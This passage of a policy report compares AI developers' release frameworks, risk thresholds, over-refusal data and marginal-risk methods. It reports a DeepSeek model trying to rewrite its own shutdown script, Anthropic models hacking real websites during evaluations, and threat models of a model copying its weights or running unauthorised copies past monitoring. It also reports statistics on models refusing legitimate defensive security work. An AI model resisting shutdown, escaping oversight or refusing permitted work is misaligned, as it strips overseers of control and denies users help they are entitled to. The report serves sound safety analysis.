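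The fullest press account is by a reporter for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek compares each new model with two reference sets. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes these as the strongest downloadable model available at the time and the leading closed models that people can reach through a programming interface. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers:

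- **L1** is for models below the strongest open-weight reference model. DeepSeek may offer them as a service and publish their weights.
- **L2** is for models that match or exceed that reference but fall short of the frontier set. DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis, which compares the remaining risk with a level the company will not accept. It must apply its safeguards strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release, and obtain explicit approval from its AI ethics committee. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages.
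- **L3** is for models that match or exceed the frontier set. They too need a red-line analysis. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless that analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has documented the margin internally.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for each kind of risk. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore be L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek also requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing it, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

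程 defines DeepSeek's L1 tier by the model's *risk*, while IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* defines it by the model's *capability*. If risk determines the tier, a very capable model might qualify for L1 because it refuses well, even though people could strip the refusals from a published copy. Refusals shouldn't affect the tier if it depends on capability. Most of the coverage, including TechNode and Exame, supports the capability definition.

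According to 程, DeepSeek divides its safeguards into three layers. The first is the model itself. The company checks where its pretraining data comes from and filters it, then uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model safer. The second is guardrails around the hosted service. The third applies to open-weight releases and includes a model card, a technical report where applicable, and licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. After release, DeepSeek watches for public reports and research about its models and takes feedback through published contact channels.

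When someone downloads an L1 model, the second layer stays on DeepSeek's servers. Most of the third layer is documentation or a way for the company to hear about problems. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek mainly uses the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter the files for almost any purpose, so any binding restriction would need separate terms. Data filtering and safety training are therefore the only measures that directly affect what a downloaded L1 model will do.

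This is the closest any of these developers comes to a policy of relying on training alone. It is weaker than an inability argument because L1 status shows only that a model is less capable than one people can already download, and that other model might be dangerous. If DeepSeek publishes a model at L2 and it becomes the new reference, slightly weaker models that would once have needed a red-line analysis can qualify for L1. DeepSeek seems to recognise part of this problem. 程 reports that its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk, but the tier depends only on the comparison with the reference model.

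The test without guardrails might also be easier to pass than it sounds. TechNode and Exame say DeepSeek switches off the protections in its hosted service to reproduce what a downloader would have. If that is all DeepSeek does, the model keeps its trained refusals, which could hide what it can do. OpenAI avoided this problem with gpt-oss by training the refusals out before testing.

Concordia AI, which DeepSeek commissioned to evaluate its V4-Pro model, published its assessment in November 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, the evaluators found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the company's guardrails and in 12 percent with them. The finding concerns the model's own conduct, not its willingness to help a criminal. But it means that safety training left a fairly common fault that the hosted service partly corrected, and anyone running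 the weights privately would have had to correct it themselves.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

The limit for DeepSeek's lowest tier rises as the rest of the industry advances. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones, proposes a fixed limit instead. A company following the template uses cheap public benchmarks to decide when it needs to run the expensive tests.

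A developer using the template treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It scores below a general capability threshold on every benchmark chosen for knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR suggests setting the scores conservatively below the best models of early 2024.
2. It scores below a set of "pre-hazard" thresholds on benchmarks related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. These scores should be well below those of both human experts and the reference models.
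3. The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the score limits blank but gives scores for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test related to laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4 percent, OpenAI's o1 scored 33 percent and the older GPT-4o scored 20 percent. A developer who wanted to stay well below all three would have to choose a limit under 20 percent. A model loses the exemption if it scores at or above the limit on any one test.

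The third condition deals with a weakness of general benchmarks. A small model trained on genetic sequences might fail a mathematics test and still be useful for designing a pathogen. METR notes that biological design tools may need measures that the template doesn't cover.

The template requires no safeguards, not even refusal training, for a model that meets all three conditions. The developer still has to watch for when the inability argument is about to fail. It must keep testing, publish the scores with each release, forecast how much more computing power would take its models over the limits, and consult an outside auditor, every three to six months in METR's example.

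When a model fails any condition, the developer begins thorough testing for dangerous abilities. METR wants that testing to match the effort an attacker with the weights might make. If the tests can't rule out serious help with chemical or biological weapons, the developer needs safeguards, "such as model refusals or input/output filters", that are robust enough to prevent meaningful uplift. Under this wording, very strong refusals alone could suffice, but the developer would have to prove that they do.

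If the limit is set at early 2024, a company starting work in late 2026 might outgrow the exemption almost immediately, because general-purpose models have improved so quickly since then. METR offers the date only as an example, but a company that keeps moving it forward would end up with something close to DeepSeek's L1.

### Whether any framework relies on training alone

The table compares the requirements in each framework's lowest relevant tier. "None specified" means the framework doesn't require the measure, though the company may use it anyway.

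| Developer | Lowest tier | Training measures | Other measures | What triggers the next tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | ASL-2 | Training to refuse harmful requests | Model card, usage policy, automated detection, checks on customers' fine-tuning, reporting channel | Reaching a capability threshold, such as significant help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic technical training |
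| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Below High | None specified | Capability testing | Reaching High, such as meaningful help for novices in creating known biological threats |
| Google | Below all tracked and critical levels | None specified | Capability testing of new frontier models | Reaching a tracked or critical level |
| Meta | Moderate or lower | None specified for catastrophic risks | Public report for Frontier AI; security measures that depend on the type of release | Ability to contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario |
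| DeepSeek | L1 | Filtered data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Guardrails on the hosted service; model card, licence terms and contact channels for published weights | Matching or exceeding the strongest open-weight reference model in a risk area |
| METR's template | Pre-frontier | None specified | Published benchmark scores, forecasts, outside auditor | Reaching any benchmark limit, or special training on chemical or biological data |

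No framework in the table states that safety training is sufficient protection. Anthropic's former standard required several other measures. OpenAI, Google, Meta and METR do not require any safeguards for releasing a below-threshold model, because they treat its lack of ability as sufficient protection against severe harm. DeepSeek combines training with other measures, but those other measures can do little to prevent misuse once the weights are published.

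These policies therefore support the argument from low capability, but they are poor evidence that training alone can handle the harms a weak model can still cause. Google and Meta both limit their frameworks to the gravest risks and leave the rest to other company policies. A chatbot that encourages someone to harm themselves could fall below every threshold in the table. Anthropic's ASL-2 list did cover such cases, because its usage policy, detection tools and reporting channel were not limited to weapons or cyberattacks.

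The distinction also explains how two companies can protect a weak hosted model in much the same way under very different rules. Meta commits to monitoring its products for malicious cyber use and checking that its deployed models refuse high-risk cyber requests. But if it switched off that monitoring for a model in the lowest tier, its stated case that the model won't cause catastrophic harm would still hold. Under Anthropic's former standard, switching off detection would have violated the policy even if the model was harmless.

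### Who decides where the thresholds go

Critics object that developers set the limits their own products must meet. A company chooses which abilities to test, writes or selects the tests, sets the pass mark and judges the result. It also loses money if a model fails. The conflict of interest is especially serious at the lowest threshold, because a model that stays below it may need no further safeguards under the framework.

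The policies leave the companies considerable room for judgment. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's tier. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn when a model may be approaching a critical level. If a model sets off an alert but Google decides that it is still far from the critical level, Google may change the threshold. An outsider would have trouble telling whether the change corrected an oversensitive test or avoided an inconvenient result. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

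DeepSeek's red lines have a similar problem. DeepSeek says that they rest mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, though ChinaTechNews reports that the policy also refers to categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The ethics committee that approves L2 releases has at least seven members. 程 says they come from management and from the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* adds that the committee may include outside experts, so they are optional.

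Developers can also change the consequences of crossing a risk threshold. In April 2026 Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, and "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for critical ones. Some flexibility is reasonable, because good safeguards can make a capable model acceptable. But if a company can rewrite its commitments as its models approach the thresholds, those commitments are weaker than their original wording suggested.

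Defenders can reply that developers have also used this freedom to make their rules stricter. The test in Meta's earlier framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The current test is whether it could "substantially contribute" to one, which more models are likely to meet. Google's tracked levels likewise cover models that its critical levels would have missed. Developers know their own systems best, and they can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can. A self-imposed threshold is also better than none, and many companies publish far less. The Actualno article cites an analysis in which the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies.

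That reply is strongest where a company has published a threshold precise enough for others to check. An outside researcher with access to a model could test it on simple capture-the-flag challenges and compare the result with Meta's 75 percent limit. METR's template would go further by making the scores public and involving an auditor. By contrast, OpenAI kept its biological thresholds for gpt-oss private, and DeepSeek requires only an internal record of its safety margin. Outsiders can run their own tests on published weights, but unless the developer gives them early access, they can't start until everyone can download the model.

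## Low-severity and repairable harms

When a weak model fails to refuse a harmful request, the resulting harm is usually far below any threshold for catastrophe. People who would rely on training alone to prevent such harms argue that society can tolerate the failures because each does little damage or damage that is easy to repair. Other industries also tolerate some failures, and their regulators have had to specify how many are acceptable.

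### How much risk a safety regulator tolerates

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. In the scheme of HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances. A broadly acceptable risk is one that people treat as trivial in daily life. In between are tolerable risks, which people put up with for the sake of a benefit such as a job or an electricity supply. For risks of death, HSE gives guideline figures for the boundaries:

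| Boundary | Chance that a given person dies in a year |
|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable / tolerable | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Tolerable / unacceptable, for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable / unacceptable, for workers | 1 in 1,000 |

A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the organisation assesses it properly, reviews it from time to time, and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In British practice, this means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001. On that basis, a precaution that would probably save a life is clearly required if it costs £100,000, but not if it costs £1 billion. Even in the lowest band, the organisation has to take any precaution that is reasonably practicable.

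A known rate of failed refusals isn't in itself a reason to withhold a model or add a filter, because the developer may also consider the filter's drawbacks and what users would lose.

Two of HSE's other rules give less support to that position. HSE expects organisations to follow authoritative good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates". If monitoring became recognised good practice for chatbots, a developer following HSE's approach could not omit it just because it estimated the harm to be low. HSE also demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly where the harm could be irreversible.

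The figures themselves don't transfer easily to chatbots. HSE calls them guidelines and applies them only to deaths, and it has no equivalent figure for an emptied bank account.

### Severity and reversibility

A developer applying this approach needs to know how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could put it right. The two don't always go together:

| Failure | Harm if it succeeds | Can anyone put it right? |
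|---|---|---|
| An insulting answer | Offence to one user | Mostly, and often the user just closes the window |
| Text for a fraud | Lost money, sometimes a victim's savings | Partly, if a bank refunds it |
| Sexual images of a real person | Lasting distress and damage to a reputation | Rarely, once copies have spread |
| Advice that pushes someone towards suicide | One death | No |
| Help with a pathogen | Possibly thousands of deaths | No |

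Harm can also be enormous in total and still largely reversible. After the CrowdStrike outage, for example, technicians could restore the crashed machines.

The argument for tolerating failures is strongest for the insult and weakest for the pathogen. It is also reasonable for fraud, as long as banks do refund victims. The images and the suicide are harder to place because the harm is small compared with a national disaster but devastating for the victim.

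Laws and company policies mostly define the most severe harms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people could therefore count as catastrophic under SB 53 but not as severe under OpenAI's framework.

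HSE also has a criterion for accidents that kill 50 people or more. HSE proposes to treat the risk as intolerable if such an accident at a major industrial site is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. SB 53 sets no comparable rate.

These definitions were written for disasters, so they give little guidance on the first four rows of the table. SB 53 counts each incident separately. If a thousand people killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to in separate conversations, their deaths would probably not meet its definition.

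### What stricter refusal costs

A developer could reduce the number of failures by training the model to refuse more. But a model that refuses more harmful requests usually also refuses more legitimate ones, a problem researchers call over-refusal.

Computer security shows the problem clearly, because defenders have to study attacks. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports a study by the security team at Scale, an AI data company. The team analysed 2,390 real requests, all from defenders, in a national competition where American students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests and gave unusable answers to some of the others.

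The refusal rate was highest for some of the most important work:

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of refusal. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". This alone doesn't prove that the words caused the refusals, since riskier tasks also use more of them. But removing statements that the user had permission, such as "I'm on the blue team", from prompts lowered the refusal rate from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, so the models seem to have treated a claim of authorisation as a sign of danger.

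One student competition can't establish an over-refusal rate for all users. But Campbell's examples show that over-refusal can itself harm safety, since a defender who gets no help may leave a system open to attack. Campbell also points out that attackers don't have to use a model that refuses.

Whether stricter refusal is worthwhile depends on how severe the harm would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's help would raise a small-time fraudster's chance of stealing $1,000 by one percentage point. Refusing to help prevents $10 of expected harm. If the stricter training also turns away 20 legitimate users, and each loses $1 worth of time, it does more harm than good. Now suppose the model's help would raise a would-be terrorist's chance of causing a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Refusing prevents $10 million of expected harm, so the developer could justify turning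 away a great many biology students. A developer may therefore reasonably accept a failure rate for fraud text that would be indefensible for pathogens.

### Making the remaining failures milder

The trade-off assumes that a model must either comply or refuse. OpenAI gave GPT-5 other options through safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues describe three changes this method makes to the earlier one used for o1 and o3, in which a model learns to reason about a written policy.

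OpenAI first rewrote its policy on illegal activity to judge requests by whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than by whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If a user says they want to blow up a building, however, it should politely refuse to answer even a general question.

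In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers follow one of three patterns. The model answers a harmless request directly. If the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it, the model gives general guidance without operational detail. If no part of the request is safe to fulfil, it declines, briefly explains why and offers an alternative.

The third change is to the reward in reinforcement learning. One reward model scores the answer's safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The answer earns

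$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks about explosives, and the scores are invented for illustration. Full instructions might score *h* = 1 for helpfulness and *s* = 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets a reward of 0.1, while a safe general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6. If the model adds slightly too much detail, *h* might rise to 0.8 while *s* falls to 0.5, and the reward drops to 0.4. The model therefore learns to be as useful as it can without becoming unsafe, and to make small safety errors rather than large ones when it does err. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so a refusal that directs the user to something useful scores better than a bare "no".

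OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. It trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's more helpful in 30 percent. The share of answers they rated plainly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion version.

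Yuan and colleagues also measured how harmful the remaining failures were. Using 620 prompts related to biological risk, they had a model grade the danger of only the answers already marked unsafe. For o3, 42.7 percent of those answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm. For GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, 14.7 percent did, including 3.7 percent that carried a high risk.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the method. In the controlled comparison on biological prompts, the two versions were about equally safe. The safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think those extra failures were probably minor. The prompts were mostly those of ordinary users, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work against a determined adversary, who would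 keep asking for the missing detail.

Still, this is good evidence that training can reduce both the number of failures and the damage a typical failure does. For fraud or petty crime, where the misuser wants a quick answer, a vague answer may prevent nearly as much harm as a refusal.

### When small harms add up

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If people send a model 10 million risky requests a week and it fails to refuse 0.1 percent of them, that is 10,000 failures a week, or about 520,000 a year. A failure rate of 0.1 percent would be excellent, and far lower than gpt-oss-120b's on OpenAI's harder test conversations.

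HSE's bands have the same problem. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain. That is below the boundary for broadly acceptable risk, but in a population of roughly 57 million it meant nearly 40 deaths a year. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity anyway, partly because the danger often fell on tenants whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. HSE accepts that a low average risk can still be intolerable because of the total harm or because it falls unfairly on vulnerable people. For a product with 800 million users, a yearly risk of one in a million for each user would mean 800 deaths a year.

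OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations that indicated possible suicidal planning or intent (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*). *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* reports that an estimated 0.07 percent of users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people may belong to more than one group. The share is much smaller when OpenAI counts messages instead of users. Only about 0.01 percent of messages contained signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025).

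OpenAI had just updated the model to handle these conversations better. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standard in its tests rose from 77 to 91 percent, and the share for psychosis rose from 27 to 92 percent. If each of the 1.2 million people had one exchange a week like those in the suicide-related tests, a 9 percent failure rate would mean 108,000 substandard answers a week, down from 276,000 before the update. The true number may well be lower, because developers often build such tests from difficult cases.

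A defender can fairly object that these figures count people who were already in distress, not people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are thinking about suicide. An answer can also fall short of OpenAI's standard without making anyone worse off. Estimating harm from the figures would require knowing what these people would have done without ChatGPT, which is the *p*₀ of the harm formula.

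Benefits add up as well as harms. HSE notes that electricity kills some people every year and saves many more. If a chatbot's failures grow in proportion to its use, so do its benefits, and a large total of harm doesn't prove that the product does more harm than good. This argument is sound when the same people bear the risk and get the benefit, but it is much less convincing when the benefit goes mainly to office workers and the risk falls mainly on people in a mental health crisis.

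Scale also changes which precautions are reasonably practicable. If each of the 10,000 weekly failures in the earlier example does $10 of expected harm, the total is about $5.2 million a year. A monitoring system that costs $1 million a year and prevents half of that harm is worth buying. If the same model received only 10,000 risky requests a week, the system would cost as much but prevent only $2,600 of harm a year. Training alone could therefore be enough for a rarely used model but not for an identical one in a popular product. Company policies that set safeguards by capability would give both models the same safeguards.

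### Failures that one person can't undo

Dollar totals and averages also don't show whether a harm can be repaired. A developer can correct a model after it has encouraged someone's suicide, but this protects only later users, not the person who died. Families have already taken such deaths to court. Similarly, when classmates pass around a fake sexual image of a woman, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. In both cases, the misuse or mistake may take one short conversation and cost nothing.

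Stricter refusal might not help people at risk of suicide, because a flat "I can't help with that" could cut off the only conversation a desperate person is having. The model needs to recognise the distress and respond well. Developers can teach it this skill, which a simple blocking filter can't provide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) credits work with more than 170 mental health experts for a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standard. This supports the case for training, though the figures are OpenAI's own measurements.

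However, OpenAI also used safeguards beyond training. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which it said apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI evidently considered automatic routing, a system-level safeguard, worth having for a harm that no catastrophe threshold covers.

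Sexual images of real people call for a different response because hardly anyone has a legitimate need for one made without the person's consent. A developer therefore loses little by refusing these requests broadly and adding a filter. Under the ALARP rule, which requires risks to be kept as low as reasonably practicable, an image service that left out the filter would have trouble defending that choice, even if each failure harms only one person.

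### Repair depends on noticing the failure

Anthropic used reversibility as a formal criterion in its Risk Report of August 2026. It applied the criterion to harm caused by the model's own misconduct inside the company, rather than by people misusing it, but the same reasoning applies to misuse. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates the report's claims one by one.

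For most reversible threats, Anthropic argues that it would probably contain the harm in time. A misbehaving model would likely need several attempts to do catastrophic damage. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors the model, the company would probably detect at least one, and it could then step in. If monitoring catches each attempt independently with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is

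$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the chance of detecting each attempt, *q*, is 5 percent, the chance of detecting at least one of 50 attempts is 92 percent, but if a single attempt can do lasting damage, the chance of detecting it is still 5 percent.

Anthropic therefore addresses irreversible threats separately. It identifies two likely routes: the model could copy its own weights to outside computers, or it could keep an unauthorised copy of itself running within the company. Anthropic claims it would probably deal with either before serious harm followed.

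The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts both arguments. He questions whether dangerous misconduct would stand out from the minor misconduct that Anthropic already sees and tolerates, and he rejects the claim that the company could contain a model that had escaped. His best evidence is a failure of detection, which matters because a long series of attempts gives protection only if someone is looking. In 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of old records, prompted by events at OpenAI.

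Misuse follows the same pattern. A fraud ring that sends thousands of messages gives a developer many chances to notice it, and the developer can close its accounts before most of the money is gone. Someone seeking help with a pathogen may need far fewer useful answers. But a developer needs monitoring to notice the fraud ring and control over access to close its accounts. A developer that relies on training alone has neither, and one that has published the weights can't correct the copies people already hold. Developers that rely on training alone can therefore treat a harm as repairable only if someone else, such as a bank, will repair it.

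Even a developer with good safeguards may take a long time to restore one that lapses. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Restoring the classifiers could protect later chats, but it couldn't take back any dangerous answer a contractor had already read.

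## The argument from small added risk

A developer can defend light protection even for a capable model that could do serious harm. If people can already do the same harm with a search engine, existing software or somebody else's model, refusing to help them prevents very little of it. On this view, the relevant risk is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do.

### Why a refusal may prevent nothing

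Suppose two models can write working ransomware. One refuses to, while the other is free to download and complies. A criminal refused by the first model can quickly switch to the second. The refusal stops only people who would give up rather than switch, and it also hinders everyone with a good reason to ask, such as the student defenders in Campbell's study. A filter on the first model wouldn't help much either, because the criminal would avoid it by switching too.

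The argument also applies to open-weight models. Removing a published model's refusals gives criminals nothing new if an equally capable model without refusals is already available. The argument is most useful to publishers of open weights, because they can't count on refusals or filters staying in place.

Society also has defences that don't depend on the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. If the filters work, one more source of phishing text adds little risk.

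Anthropic has built a version of the argument into the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic explains that it tries to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If many models could find the same flaw, the company would rather let Fable find and fix it, because defenders gain more from knowing about flaws than attackers do. In practice, the filters still block a large share of these requests as a safety margin. Anthropic uses the comparison with other models to decide what a filter should let through, while someone who relies on training alone has to argue that the comparison makes the filter unnecessary.

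That conclusion doesn't follow just because someone could already do the harm. People used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of real women long before image generators existed, but it took skill and time, and a tool that only experts can use is no alternative for a novice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a more careful test for whether a danger is "net new", based on whether existing tools could already produce the outcome at the same scale, for the same kind of attacker and at the same cost.

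### The method of Kapoor and colleagues

By early 2024 the dispute over open weights had become muddled, partly because the two sides were comparing models with different things. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, published a summary of the paper that uses a study from MIT as a cautionary tale. The study had looked at the dangers of open models without comparing them with closed models or a web search. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps, adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats:

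1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Work out how much of this harm happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child abuse images.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Ask what open models add, given the first three steps.
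5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.** Defences can improve in response to a new threat, and models may help to improve them.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** An estimate may depend, for example, on how fast models improve or how quickly criminals adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low in the first, the use of open models to find software vulnerabilities automatically. Attackers already had programs for this, such as fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it fails. The team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems.

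The second case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. This harm also existed already, as a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images with earlier techniques. But people could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the result on a laptop or a phone. There were documented victims, and the models were too widespread to recall. The team judged the marginal risk considerable and thought it more promising to act against the specially tailored models and the sites that spread the images than to try to contain the general models.

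The first verdict depended on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Anthropic was trying to keep attackers from using the strongest vulnerability-finding abilities of its model Fable 5. Fable 5 is hosted, so this doesn't show that any open model has become dangerous in the same way. But it does mean that nobody should reuse the 2024 verdict for a 2026 release without redoing the analysis.

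Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk to society.

This finding shows only that critics had not proved the added risk to be large. A developer who wants to leave out other safeguards and rely on training alone needs grounds for thinking the added risk is small. For biological weapons, the paper could cite some evidence of this from two early 2024 studies, in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with the internet. But those studies tested models much weaker than current ones.

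The paper says its method can't settle whether to release a model. The method doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits, and it can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of. It also identifies defences that several companies would have to coordinate, but gives them no reason to do so.

### The US government's version

Later in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in a report on powerful models with widely available weights. An executive order from President Biden had required the report. The definition in NTIA's *Background*, one of its chapters, sets three conditions, all of which a risk must meet to count as marginal:

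- The risk is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small for the report to cover.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights people can already download.

The third condition follows from the fact that a government can't withdraw a model once it has been released. The first condition excludes a lot, because any danger that a hosted model and a downloadable one share equally isn't marginal in this sense, however large it is.

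That makes the definition suitable for deciding whether open models needed special rules, as the agency had to do, but less suitable for deciding how much protection a model needs. NTIA warned against the second use. It wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the risks of both kinds of system need managing.

The agency found too little evidence to show which risks met all three conditions. Most research tests models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. No one knew much about how well different safeguards work, either. NTIA acknowledged that the protections on closed models might add significant safety, which would make the gap between closed and open models larger than it looked.

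NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommended monitoring developments and keeping the option to restrict open weights, but not restricting them "at this time." According to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the monitoring was to include how long open models take to gain a capability after it appears in leading closed ones. During that lag, officials could in principle spot a danger before it reached open models.

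President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release open weights. Since then, the idea of marginal risk has mainly influenced the rules companies write for themselves.

### What to compare the model with

Any claim about added risk needs a baseline. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts two ways of choosing one. A static historical standard permanently fixes the acceptable risk at some date, such as 2023. A marginal assessment compares the model with what is already possible when the developer makes the decision.

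The Forum sees drawbacks in both static standards and marginal assessments. A static standard is clear and consistent, but a company that keeps to one may fall behind less careful competitors, and the standard doesn't adjust when the world's dangers change for reasons unrelated to AI. A marginal assessment keeps up with such changes, but it can let the total risk grow unnoticed.

A developer can also choose among several present-day baselines, and the choice can change whether the added risk counts as significant. Suppose an open-weight model gives a novice an 8 percent chance of completing some attack, and its developer considers an increase of 5 percentage points or more significant.

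| Baseline | Novice's chance without the new model | Increase | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world without AI | 1% | 7 points | Yes |
| Online resources of 2023 | 2% | 6 points | Yes |
| Best open-weight model today | 5% | 3 points | No |
| Best model of any kind today | 10% | None | No |

The model is the same in every row. It needs strong safeguards under either of the first two baselines, but under the others its developer can publish the weights and rely on whatever refusals remain.

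The last row can also mislead, because it assumes that the novice can use the best model freely. Suppose that model is hosted, and only one novice in five gets past its safeguards. The other four have to use the best open-weight model, which gives them a 5 percent chance of success, and the new release raises that chance to 8 percent. Averaged over all five, the release adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 percentage points, not zero. A developer who compares an unguarded release with the raw ability of a well-guarded rival will miss this added risk. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a hosted model is safe just because it has safeguards. To avoid both mistakes, the analyst has to find out how well the rival's safeguards work in practice.

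Developers use most of these baselines, and some use more than one. OpenAI and Anthropic have used fixed dates for their biological thresholds, but OpenAI's study of gpt-oss also compared the model with the best open-weight models of the time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. DeepSeek's lowest tier depends on a comparison with the strongest open-weight model.

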